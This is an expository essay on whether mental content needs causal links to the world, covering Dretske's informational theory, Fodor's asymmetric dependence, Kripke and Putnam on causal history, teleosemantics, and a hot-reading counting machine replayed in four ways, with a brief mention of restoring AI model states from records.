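# Does Meaning Need a Causal Link to the World? Counterfactual Dependence, Causal History and Replayed Computations

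## Meaning, experience and four ways to repeat a computation

Intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. These examples come from *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987). The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. Its modern use comes from Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher and psychologist who thought aboutness separates the mental from the physical. The term has no special tie to intentions in the everyday sense. An intention to finish a job is about finishing the job in the same way that a fear of dogs is about dogs.

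A state's *content* is what it is about, or what it represents as being so. Philosophers disagree about where content comes from. Some trace it to past causal contact with the thing the state is about, some to what the state would have done if things had been different, and some to neither. A related dispute concerns conscious experience. A computer can repeat a computation from a recording, and the repetition can go through the same states as the original but with quite different causes. Whether the repetition has the original's meaning or experience depends on which of those causes matter.

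### Content and error

The belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on other days. A state that could never be false would not be a belief about the weather. For this reason, many philosophers think that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

The content of a word or thought is different from the object it is about. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, shows this with two words from W. V. O. Quine, "renate" (an animal with kidneys) and "cordate" (an animal with a heart). The words are true of exactly the same animals, yet calling Dolly the sheep a renate tells a listener something different from calling her a cordate. Some contents have no object. A belief in Poseidon and a belief in Santa Claus are different beliefs, though neither Poseidon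 nor Santa Claus exists. Nobody has ever causally interacted with Poseidon, so causation's role in content, whatever it is, cannot simply be to link each thought to its object.

The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because people who have heard of him use those marks in a language. Their meaning is *derived*, that is, it comes from the meaning of something else, in this case the thoughts of writers and readers. A meaning that does not come from other meanings is *original* (some philosophers prefer "intrinsic"). On the usual view, thoughts have original meaning, while words, maps and petrol gauges have derived meaning. John Searle holds a version of this view, in which the meaning of language rests on a more basic, biological intentionality of the mind and brain (as summarised in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*).

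Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction. On his view, a shopping list held in memory has exactly the same standing as one on paper. He considers a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state that its owners read as "quarter received". Occasionally a worthless slug puts it into the same state, which counts as a mistake. Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 were made from the same metal stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine cannot tell the two coins apart. If the machine is shipped to Panama, its mechanism does not change, and the same objects still put it into the same state. But its new owners want quarter-balboas, so accepting a US quarter now counts as a mistake.

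Few people object to the idea that what counts as an error by the machine depends on its users and its past, since its meaning is derived anyway. Dennett says the same of human beings. Searle, Jerry Fodor and others he lists as opponents disagree. They think there is a fact about what a person's thought means, whether or not anyone is around to interpret it.

Experience is different from content. Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) supplied the usual definition, that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism. A petrol gauge has derived content, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be one. It is less clear whether there can be experience without content. A throbbing pain seems to be about nothing, but Speaks points out that people feel pains as located somewhere in the body. Some philosophers think a pain represents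 damage there.

### Three links to the world

Discussions of a state's "connection" to the world tend to conflate three things. *Causal history* is the past events, including learning and selection, that produced the state or the mechanism that makes it. *Present causal contact* means that the thing the state is about is acting on the system now. *Counterfactual dependence* means that the state would have been different if that thing had been different. Ordinary perception involves all three. When someone looks at a kettle, their eyes have an evolutionary past, light from the kettle is reaching them, and a teapot in its place would have looked different.

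Present contact, causal history and counterfactual dependence are easily separated, though. Suppose a clerk felt the heat of a room yesterday and wrote "hot" in a logbook. Even if the room burned down overnight, ending any present contact, the entry still depends on how the room was yesterday, because the clerk would have written "cold" had it been cold. Now suppose a supervisor wanted the page to read "hot" and would have changed any other entry. The heat still caused the entry, because the supervisor never had to intervene, but the entry no longer depends on the heat, since the page would read "hot" either way. A thermometer with a jammed needle has contact without dependence, because the room warms the metal but the needle doesn't move. And a new thermometer that reads "cold" in a cold room would have read "hot" had the room been hot, even though it has never been exposed to heat itself,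 as its designers have.

Something similar is possible with the internal states of AI models. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports an experiment that restored a model's state from a detached record and compared what followed with the live continuation. In 24 of 96 such checks across eight models, the output was identical. The median difference was 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ in Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. So a state with a new causal history went on almost exactly as the old one did. This result doesn't settle whether the restored state kept its content. Many philosophers, including most defenders of theories that tie content to function, think that two physically identical beings could differ in what their thoughts are about.

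### A machine that counts hot readings

Here, a computation is a rule that maps an input I and a current state S to a next state S′ and an output O. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, writes each clause of such a rule as (I, S) → (S′, O). A physical process *implements* an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. Philosophers dispute what implementation requires.

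Consider a machine that counts consecutive hot readings of a room, up to two, and sounds an alarm at two. It has a single register, which holds 0, 1 or 2 and starts at 0. If s is the current state and f the rule, then

- f(s, hot) = min(s + 1, 2)
- f(s, cold) = 0

and the alarm sounds whenever the new state is 2. On the readings hot, hot, cold, hot, hot the machine passes through 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, with the alarm at the second and fifth readings. Had the third reading been hot, it would have passed through 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, and the alarm would have sounded at every reading from the second on.

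With three states and two possible inputs, the rule has six clauses. The run just described uses three of them: 0 with hot, 1 with hot, and 2 with cold. Under the rule, the machine would have stayed at 2 on a third hot reading, but nothing in the run shows this. Chalmers calls the states a system goes through on a particular run a *trace*, and a trace alone is not enough to determine which rule produced it. For example, a rotating dial with no thermometer, which starts at 0 and turns to 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, has the same trace as the counting machine.

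*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2018) gives an even smaller example. One program applies "and" to two registers and another applies "or". When the two registers happen to hold the same value, both programs leave the computer in the same state. They would produce different states only if the values differed.

A system is *counterfactually correct* if it would also have gone through the right states given inputs or intermediate states that did not occur. The counting machine is counterfactually correct, but the dial is not. This property is easy to confuse with counterfactual dependence, which relates a state to a particular thing, such as a room. Counterfactual correctness concerns the whole system and the rule it is supposed to follow.

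### Four runs with the same states

Suppose someone recorded the machine's readings (hot, hot, cold, hot, hot) and states (1, 2, 0, 1, 2) on Monday. On Friday the register goes through the same sequence of states. This could happen in at least four ways.

In a *live run*, the thermometer reads Friday's room, which happens to repeat Monday's pattern.

In a *re-run on recorded inputs*, the same program computes again but takes its five readings from Monday's tape. Each state, together with the next reading, still causes the state that follows.

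In a *state playback*, a mechanism reads Monday's five states from the recording and sets the register to each in turn. The register holds 1 at the fourth step because the recording has a 1 in fourth place, and the register's previous state, 0, has no effect on this.

A *guarded playback* is a state playback with a standby copy of the program attached. At every step a checking device compares the register, and a tape of Monday's readings that runs alongside, with the recording. If anything differed, the standby copy would take over from that point. Nothing does differ, so the standby copy sits idle from beginning to end. (Tim Maudlin built an argument about consciousness on a machine of this sort.)

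The table gives the states that each run would have shown on Friday under four changes. "Same" means 1, 2, 0, 1, 2.

| | (a) Friday's room is hot at the third reading | (b) Monday's room was hot at the third reading | (c) Someone changes the third reading to hot during Friday's run | (c) Someone forces the register from 0 to 1 after the third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live run | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Same: it uses no recording | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 |
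| Re-run on recorded inputs | Same | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 |
| State playback | Same | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Same: it reads no inputs | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| Guarded playback | Same | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, with the standby idle | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, as the standby takes over | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, as the standby takes over |

The guarded playback's entry under (a) depends on how the machine is designed. Friday's room doesn't affect the playback because its checking device reads a tape. If that device were connected to a live thermometer instead, a hot third reading on Friday would activate the standby copy, and the entry would match the live run's. Anyone who uses such a machine in an argument needs to specify what "anything" covers in "if anything differed".

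The state playback is the odd case. If we force its register to 1 after the third step, the fourth and fifth states stay the same, so its states no longer depend on one another. But if Monday's run had gone differently, the third and fourth states would have changed together, as the rule requires.

Both things are true because the computing happened on Monday. If r₁ to r₅ are Monday's readings and s₁ to s₅ are Monday's states, then sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, rₜ), with s₀ = 0. The playback's states, p₁ to p₅, are copies of Monday's states, so pₜ = sₜ. The fourth playback state, p₄, is a copy of s₄, which was computed from s₃ and r₄, and s₃ was computed partly from r₃. So p₄ depends on how warm the room was at Monday's third reading, but it depends on it through s₃, not through p₃.

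The rotating dial shows the same five numbers, but its register never uses a rule about heat, and no change to Monday's room would have altered any of the numbers. A playback, unlike the dial, still depends on the room in the recording, although it no longer depends on the present room and its states no longer depend on the ones before them.

For the same reason, Standish's remark that a played-back recording of register states will be "physically indistinguishable from the running of the original computation" needs qualifying. It is true of the sequence of states in the register but not of the whole device, because in a replay different parts set the register and a small change to one state has different effects. Standish allows for some additional machinery later in the paper, and much of the dispute is about how much that machinery matters. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated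 Consciousness* (2026) describes the problem with simple replay as too few counterfactuals, whereas in Maudlin's machine the counterfactuals are present but depend on inactive structure.

### What fixes content, and what experience requires

The rest of this report addresses two questions. The first is what determines a state's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides this into why a state has any content at all and why it has the particular content it does. Most of the literature addresses the second part. Speaks lists some candidate answers. A state might get its content from what actually causes it, from what would cause it under ideal conditions, from what it varied with during a period of learning, or from its biological function. Learning and function belong to causal history, while what would cause the state is a matter of counterfactual dependence. Other philosophers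 try to explain content by a state's relations to other states, without requiring a link to the world. For the counting machine, the question is whether the register of a state playback that holds 2 on Friday still represents two hot readings in a row. If it does, the readings would seem to be Monday's. The machine's meanings are presumably derived, but the same question arises for states whose meaning might be original.

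The other question is what a process must do to have experiences. *Computational functionalism* is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mind, including experience. In much of this debate, that view is set against a claim about *supervenience*. One thing supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. In Standish's example, speech supervenes on the motion of air molecules because saying "hello" and saying "hi" require different motions.

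The counting program could be replaced by one so rich that its live run is a conscious mind, if any computation is. The four runs would still put the registers through the same states. If experience supervenes on that sequence of states alone, all four runs have it. If each state must bring about the next, the live run and the re-run qualify, but the state playback does not. If counterfactual correctness is required, the guarded playback would seem to qualify after all, because of parts that never do anything. If a mind needs present contact with its surroundings, the re-run does not qualify, even though it carries out every step of the program.

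## Meaning as dependence: what would cause the state

Smoke in a forest means fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years, even if nobody ever looks at them. Causal theories of content try to explain the content of thought in terms of this kind of meaning. In the version based on dependence, often called *informational*, a state is about whatever it reliably varies with.

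The view is attractive largely because it doesn't need an interpreter to give a state its meaning. If a brain state is about horses because it depends on horses, it can have original meaning in a purely physical world. The view also does better than an older one that explains representation by resemblance. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern discussion, considered a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* retells the example, the picture resembles both sisters equally, and it could still be a picture of Judy if it had come out looking very little like her. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

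### Dretske's condition

Stampe's photograph is about the person who actually caused it. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) puts the weight on lawful dependence instead. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated the central definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

- P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, and
- P(s is F, given k alone) < 1,

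where k is whatever the receiver already knows. So a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, the probability that there is petrol in the tank is exactly 1.

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1, which is a very demanding condition. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both, since the probability of both might be under 0.9. Second, Dretske accepted the *xerox principle*, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With two links of 0.91 each, the probability from end to end can drop to about 0.83, so C might not carry the information that A even though each link met the threshold. Third,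 any threshold below 1 would break the connection between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know just from those proportions that the ball is red.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement of probability 1 was a mistake, but not fatal to Dretske's general plan. The obvious worry is that nothing is that certain, because the spring in a gauge might always break. Dretske answered that we measure information against a background of stable conditions, which he called *channel conditions*, and don't count failures of that background among the possibilities. He compared this to calling a room empty when it contains dust and air. He admitted that what we choose to hold fixed is partly a pragmatic matter.

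The dependence must also support counterfactuals. Suppose a thermometer reads 72°F in a room at 72°F, and another room happens to be at 72°F as well. The thermometer carries information only about its own room, because it would not have read 72°F unless that room had been at 72°F. This requirement also makes information somewhat fine-grained, as thoughts are. If all the spheres around here are plastic only by accident, a state can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic.

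However, information in this sense can't be false. If the tank is empty, no gauge carries the information that there is petrol in it. Beliefs can be false, so a belief's content must be something other than the information it carries at the time. Dretske's solution was to identify a belief's content with the kind of information that states of its type acquired, through learning, the role of carrying.

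### Horses, and cows on dark nights

HORSE is the mental symbol that occurs when someone thinks of a horse, and each occurrence is a *token* of HORSE. Robert Cummins's *Covariance II* sets out what Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, which holds that a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens. On this theory, HORSE means horse because horses reliably cause tokens of HORSE.

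But cows on dark nights cause HORSE too. We would like to say that someone who sees a cow in the dark and thinks HORSE has made a mistake, but the crude theory doesn't allow this. If cows on dark nights reliably cause HORSE, they are among the things HORSE is true of, so the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night" and the thought is correct. Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* points out that the crude theory can make no sense of error at all, because the same problem arises for every possible error.

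Something other than a dog can cause a person to use the concept DOG, even when the person makes no error. If someone asks what kind of animal is named Fido, the question may well make the hearer think of a dog. The hearer hasn't misperceived anything, but DOG still does not mean "dog or question about Fido".

One solution is to count only what causes the symbol under normal conditions. Stampe proposed something like this, on the model of tree rings, which give a tree's age only if the weather has been normal. In good light and at close range, cows don't cause HORSE. But questions about Fido cause DOG even under normal conditions, so this restriction doesn't exclude them. Fodor also asked why a symbol's meaning in good light should still be its meaning in the dark, since HORSE might mean horse by day and "horse or cow" by night.

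Dretske's appeal to learning has a similar weakness. Suppose a teacher trains a pupil on horses in good light, and the evening after the last lesson the pupil meets a cow in the dark and thinks HORSE. Fodor objected that the same cow would have caused HORSE if it had turned up a day earlier, during the training. So we could equally say that the pupil had learned a symbol for "horse or cow on a dark night". We could reply that the teacher meant the pupil to learn only about horses, but that would explain the pupil's meaning in terms of the teacher's.

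### Fodor's conditions

Fodor's own solution compares the causes with one another. Cows on dark nights cause HORSE only because horses do. Horses, on the other hand, don't cause HORSE because cows do. He called this *asymmetric dependence*. The version in "A Theory of Content" (1990) has four conditions, which Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists. Applied to HORSE, they are:

1. It is a law that horses cause HORSE.
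2. Horses actually cause some tokens of HORSE.
3. If anything other than a horse causes HORSE, its power to do so depends asymmetrically on the power of horses to do so.
4. Things other than horses actually cause some tokens of HORSE.

A symbol that meets all four conditions means horse. Fodor offered them only as sufficient conditions, so a symbol that fails one might still have a meaning for some other reason.

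The "law" in the first condition can have exceptions. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, compares Fodor's laws to a geologist's claim that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another. Such a claim can support counterfactuals despite its exceptions.

The third condition matters most. If horses lost their power to cause HORSE, cows on dark nights would lose it too, since they cause HORSE only by being mistaken for horses. If everyone carried a good torch, cows on dark nights would stop causing HORSE, but horses would still cause it. The dependence runs only one way, so HORSE means horse, and a person who thinks HORSE in front of a cow is wrong. The same applies to questions, because a question about Fido causes DOG only in someone whose DOG symbol already responds to dogs.

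Fodor required this dependence to hold at a single time. In Pavlov's experiments, a bell came to make dogs salivate because food already did, but salivation is not a thought about food. In an unusual case, someone might learn to apply DOG to dogs by watching only foxes, and DOG would still not mean fox. The relevant dependence is therefore which causal links would fail *now* if another failed, not how one link developed from another.

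The fourth condition is about what Fodor called robustness. A thought of a horse is still a thought of a horse when a cow, a picture, a smell or another thought causes it. In this way it differs from smoke, which means fire only where there is a fire.

The second condition looks out of place because it is about what has actually happened. If HORSE needs some tokens that horses actually caused, then a symbol's meaning depends on its past. Fodor seems to have been undecided about this even in 1990. In *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, Aydede (1997) omits the condition when presenting Fodor's theory from the same essay, and quotes a passage from it in which Fodor calls the actual history of a word's tokens "semantically irrelevant". According to Aydede, Fodor was experimenting at the time with a requirement of actual causal contact.

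Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment best shows the appeal of such a requirement. On Twin Earth, the lakes contain XYZ, a liquid that ordinary people can't tell from water. An Earth person taken there would apply WATER to XYZ. If only dispositions count, WATER seems to mean "H₂O or XYZ", even for people who have never left Earth. The second condition avoids this result because XYZ has never caused an Earth person to use WATER. But no unicorn has ever caused anyone to use UNICORN either, so under this condition Fodor would need to treat UNICORN as a compound of simpler symbols.

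He later dropped the requirement. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor discussed the philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a being with a person's dispositions but none of that person's past. He held that it would have the same thoughts as the person because "it's the counterfactuals that count for content". Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997), describe the book's theory as one on which content consists only of causal or lawful relations to the world. To deal with Twin Earth, Fodor now argued that XYZ is impossible under the actual laws of nature, and that any real cases of the same kind are accidents that psychology can ignore. Aydede thinks that, to be consistent, Fodor should have accepted that WATER means "H₂O or XYZ" for anyone who can't tell them apart.

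Fodor's later theory does not require a concept to have a particular causal history. Jesse Prinz's theory requires a concept both to vary lawfully with its object and to have come from an encounter with that object. Artiga (2012) describes it as a combination of Fodor's theory and Dretske's.

### Horse, retinal image or light

A horse causes the thought HORSE by way of reflected light and an image on the retina. Dretske's definition doesn't explain why the thought is about the horse rather than the light or the image. If HORSE carries information about the image, and the image carries information about the horse, then by the xerox principle HORSE carries information about both. Dretske accepted that a signal has no single informational content.

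Asymmetric dependence might seem to imply, wrongly, that HORSE is a symbol for a retinal image rather than for horses. Suppose, for simplicity, that every horse produces the same retinal image. If that image could no longer cause HORSE, horses couldn't cause it either. But if horses began to look different, the image would still cause HORSE whenever it occurred. So horses' power to cause HORSE depends on the image's power to do so, and not the other way round.

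Fodor replied that there is no such image. In his example, people detect cows by a glimpse, a whiff or a noise, and someone with the right background beliefs can detect one from almost anything. He held that such an endless list of alternatives can't be the meaning of a simple symbol. Boghossian doubts this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument.

It explains why HORSE doesn't mean any particular image, but it is much less clear that it makes every other connection depend on the one between horses and HORSE. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we could break that connection by changing how horses look, sound and smell, and each of the old stimuli would still cause HORSE. If we instead stopped one stimulus from causing HORSE, horses would still cause it through the others. With many routes, there may be no single law on which all the others depend, in which case nothing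 meets the third condition.

### Things nobody has met

Once Fodor gives up the second condition, he has a simple explanation of how UNICORN can mean unicorns even though there are none. If there were any, they would cause UNICORN. This explanation isn't available to a theory that requires past contact with the thing meant.

Putnam doubts that Fodor's account extends to witches. Witches are supposed to have magical powers, and he suspects that the idea of magic is incoherent. If it is, witches couldn't cause WITCH in any possible situation. Even if they could, facts about what magical beings would cause don't belong to any natural science, and Fodor wanted to explain meaning in terms that natural science could accept.

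Putnam's other example, which involves no magic, is the word "superbillionaire", meaning someone with at least a hundred billion dollars. Suppose there are five or six such people, who keep their wealth secret and never use the word. They never cause anyone to say "superbillionaire", but the word still refers to them. Fodor could say that they *would* cause people to say it if people knew the relevant facts. Putnam replies that we can't tell which facts are relevant without already knowing what the word means. Fodor could instead limit his theory to words that have no definition. But Putnam argues that we have to interpret the language first to find out which words those are, and Fodor's theory was meant to make that unnecessary.

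This objection is stronger against a theory of language than against a theory of simple perceptual states. SUPERBILLIONAIRE is quite plausibly built out of other concepts, so a theory of how the simplest symbols get their meaning would not have to explain it if a further theory explained how those symbols combine.

### Which possible situations count

Every version of the view depends on what a state would do in situations that have not arisen, so it needs to specify which situations count. Ned Block objected that any sound or squiggle might have meant something else. There are possible worlds in which "cow" means tree, and there trees, not cows, cause people to say "cow". So, he argued, it can't be true that nothing would cause "cow" if cows didn't. Fodor answered that we should change one thing and leave everything else equal. A world in which cows no longer cause "cow" is closer to ours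 than one in which trees have also started to cause it.

That seems a fair answer to Block, but some problematic causes exist in the actual world. If HORSE is a pattern of firing neurons, a well-placed microelectrode could set it off, and would do so whether or not horses could. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this objection in 1994. It applies to almost any brain state, and one can't dismiss it by saying the electrode works only in distant possible worlds. If the objection holds, the third condition is rarely or never satisfied.

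Fodor had criticised rival theories for needing a special kind of situation in which only horses could cause HORSE. Boghossian argues that Fodor's own theory, asymmetric dependence, needs one too, because if there is no nearby world in which horses alone cause HORSE, nothing distinguishes dependence on horses from dependence on some mixture of causes.

A dependence theory also has to say how far away a possible cause may be. In a 1990 footnote, Fodor suggested that WATER doesn't cover XYZ if the nearest XYZ is too far away for the speaker ever to reach. Aydede imagines two tribes, one living beside H₂O and the other beside XYZ, separated by a mountain pass that a taboo forbids anyone to cross. It is unclear whether the first tribe counts as able to reach the XYZ, or whether it matters if their descendants could twenty generations later. When Aydede put the general problem to him, Fodor declined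 to give a criterion and said that all he needed was the notion of a local law. Dretske's channel conditions leave room for the same kind of choice. On both accounts, there is an objective fact about what a state depends on only after we have decided what to hold fixed.

### Does the asymmetry presuppose meaning?

Several critics in the 1990s charged that Fodor's account is circular. Fodor explains the meaning of HORSE by the fact that cows on dark nights cause HORSE only because horses do. But considered as physical events, tokens of HORSE are just neurons firing, and many things could make neurons fire independently of one another. The natural explanation for the asymmetry is that HORSE means horse and the person has mistaken the cow for a horse, which relies on the meaning that the asymmetry was supposed to explain.

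Putnam makes a related point with the word "soldier". Soldiers cause people to say it, and so do people who pretend to be soldiers. If pretenders didn't, the word would probably have a different meaning, so soldiers wouldn't cause people to say it either, and the dependence would run both ways. Fodor could avoid this by imagining people who are never fooled by a pretender. Putnam answers that such people are very unlike us, and that to describe what they know, we have to assume that they can already refer to things.

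Fodor defended his conditions on the grounds that they mention only laws and the dependence of one law on another. He regarded laws as relations between properties, which hold regardless of what anyone means. A person's beliefs and intentions may be part of the mechanism that keeps a law in force, but the conditions don't mention the mechanism. Aydede allows that one can generalise over mechanisms like this. But he objects when Fodor explains why "water" excludes XYZ by citing people's settled policy of using the word for one kind of stuff, because a policy is itself a state with content.

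The defence shows that the definition isn't circular, but it helps less with applying the theory. If our only reason to think that cows cause HORSE because horses do, and not the reverse, is that we already know what HORSE means, then the theory could be true and still not let us work out the content of a state in an unfamiliar brain or machine.

### Monday's room and Friday's room

The machine that counts hot readings has 2 in its register at the second step of Friday's run. The register can hold 2 only if the last two readings were hot. So in the live run, as long as the thermometer works, the register carries the information that Friday's room was hot at both readings.

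In the re-run on recorded inputs, the register carries the information that Monday's room was hot at the first two readings. This follows from the xerox principle, because the register carries information about the tape and the tape carries information about the room. The register carries no information about Friday's room, even if that room happens to follow the same pattern, for the same reason that Dretske's thermometer carries no information about another room at 72°F.

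The state playback adds one more copy to the chain without loss, so its register carries the same information about Monday's room as the re-run's does. None of its states brings about the next, but Dretske's definition doesn't require that. The states also carry information about one another. In a faithful playback the register holds 1 only after holding 0, so given the fourth state, the probability that the third was 0 is 1.

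If the checking device in the guarded playback reads Monday's tape, the playback's register carries information about Monday's room, as the plain playback's does. If the device reads a live thermometer instead, a change in either Monday's room or Friday's room alone would produce a mismatch and activate the standby copy, which would put the register in the right state for Friday. The register therefore depends on Friday's room and not on Monday's, although every number in it actually came from Monday's recording. On an informational view, the register is about Friday's room, even though that room did not cause its state.

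Unlike a representation, information can't be false, so this doesn't yet settle what any of these states represents. If Friday's room is freezing while the re-run's register holds 2, the register could be wrong about Friday or right about Monday. Fodor's theory doesn't determine which, because it gives the meaning of a type of symbol, and Putnam says he does not know what Fodor would say about particular tokens.

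On Aydede's reading of Fodor, we determine what 2 means as a type by holding the internal mechanism fixed and varying almost everything outside it. The live run and the re-run use the same program, which would respond in the same way to the same inputs, so 2 has the same meaning in both. That meaning may not involve heat, however. The machine has only one input channel, so Fodor's reply about endless stimuli is not available, and 2 seems to mean two "hot" signals in a row, whether a thermometer or a tape supplied them. A program with many senses and extensive background knowledge would more plausibly represent the room.

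The state playback's mechanism would copy any recording into the register, including a recording of coin tosses. If we hold only that mechanism fixed, the 2 in the register does not depend on heat or on "hot" signals. To restore the dependence, we have to count Monday's machine and tape as part of the mechanism.

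## Meaning from the past: causal history and acquired function

Monday's machine and tape are part of the playback's past. They are hard to fit into a theory that bases content only on what a state would do, but many philosophers think a theory of content must take the past into account. The reason is easiest to see with names.

### Names, water and vats

Most people who have heard of Richard Feynman know only that he was a physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from other physicists. Saul Kripke pointed out in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, that they can still talk about him. In another of Kripke's examples, all most people believe about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man named Schmidt actually proved it and Gödel took the credit. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt.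 But these people are surely talking about Gödel, and believe something false about him.

Kripke's alternative was that a name refers through a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and others pick it up from them, each intending to use it for the same person as the previous speaker did. Someone at the far end of the chain refers to Feynman because her use of the name goes back to him. This needs very little counterfactual dependence. If Feynman had walked into the room, she might not have said "Feynman", and an impostor could easily have made her say it.

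A causal chain can fail to preserve a name's reference. Gareth Evans observed in 1973 that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report and applied the name to the island, apparently intending to use it as his informants did. The name now refers to the island, so reference must depend on more than the start of the chain. But the centuries of later use that changed the reference are also part of the name's history.

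Putnam's Twin Earth, from "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), makes a similar case for words like "water". He set the story in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, so an Earth speaker and her twin would say the same things about any sample of liquid. But her word refers to H₂O and her twin's refers to XYZ. This doesn't yet show that the past matters, because the twins also live among different liquids now. Swapping the twins separates the two factors. Donald Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001) holds that after the swap, each is wrong when she looks at a glass and says "Here's a glass of water". If present surroundings fixed the meaning of the word, each would be right.

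Davidson conceded that this example might not be enough, since someone could insist that "water" applies to any stuff sufficiently like water to drink and sail on. His own, more general reason was that nobody could work out what anyone else means without connections between what causes people to hold sentences true and what those sentences mean. For example, if only sightings of the moon cause someone to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but he thought that all thought and language must depend at some point on direct historical connections.

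In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied the idea to a whole mind. He began with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and Putnam said it hasn't drawn him. He then imagined that all sentient creatures are, and always have been, brains in a vat, with a computer supplying experiences of an ordinary world. The vat and the computer came about by chance, so there is no programmer whose experience of real trees could link the brains to trees.

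Putnam's argument that such a brain cannot think that it is in a vat goes roughly as follows.

1. A word refers to vats only if it has the right kind of causal connection with vats.
2. A lifelong vat brain's word "vat" has no such connection. The brain's own vat helps to cause its use of "vat", but only as it helps to cause its use of "tree" and every other word.
3. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking about vats. If its word refers to anything, it refers to something like the vats in its simulated world, or the parts of the program that produce them.
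4. The brain is not in a vat of that kind, so its thought is false.
5. The same thought is also false for anyone who isn't in a vat at all.
6. So whether I am a lifelong vat brain or an ordinary person, my thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false.

Critics have mostly attacked the next step, from "my thought is false" to "I am not a brain in a vat". To take it, I have to know what my thought means, and it is unclear how I could know this without first knowing whether I am in a vat. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, describes a widespread response of this kind, on which Putnam's argument would put the meanings of our own words beyond our knowledge. Ludwig rejects that response, but he objects to the way Putnam argues for the causal theory of reference. That objection matters more here, because steps 2 and 3 depend entirely on the first step,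 and someone who thinks the brain's states get their content from one another will deny that step.

Putnam's argument doesn't apply to a brain that someone put in a vat yesterday. That brain learned "vat" among real vats, so it can think that it is in one, and be right. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* describes the argument as an apparent refutation of only *a version* of the hypothesis. When the brain thinks "that tree is in leaf", there is no tree for "that tree" to refer to. But its belief that oaks lose their leaves in winter is still about oaks, although the brain no longer has any contact with them. After many years in the vat, its words might come to mean something else, as "Madagascar" did.

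### Functions

Kripke's chain depends on each speaker's intention to use a name as the previous speaker did, and intentions already have content. The start of the chain also depends on what a speaker has in mind, because someone who points at an animal and says "horse" is in causal contact with a horse, a mammal and the visible surface of a horse, and has to mean one of these. To explain original meaning by the past, we need a kind of history that can produce meaning without relying on anyone's intentions. The obvious candidates are natural selection and learning.

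Teleosemantics is the view that a state's content depends on the function its mechanism acquired in one of these ways. "Function" here means what something is for, as hearts are for pumping blood. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, Karen Neander defines an organ's function, roughly, as whatever organs of its type did that caused natural selection to favour them, by helping its owner's ancestors survive and reproduce. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which it wouldn't if its function were just something it was disposed to do.

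Ruth Millikan reached a historical view of functions by thinking about copying. Matthen's *Millikan's Historical Kinds* explains that, on her view, a copied item's function depends on the earlier items it came from and the circumstances in which some copies survived and others did not. Matthen notes that not everyone accepts the historical view. On most versions of it, functions can come from learning as well as evolution, and a mechanism with a function can pass one on to something new that it produces. These other sources help the view account for thoughts about telephones, because natural selection has had no opportunity to favour such thoughts.

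A function need not be something that usually happens. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still their function. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses this to explain how a signal can mean something that rarely causes it. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for eagles, and monkeys that hear it look up. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. Looking up at a cloud is wasted effort, so the call is beneficial only when there is an eagle. It therefore means "eagle", and most of the calls are false. A theory that equated the call's meaning with its typical cause could not easily explain this.

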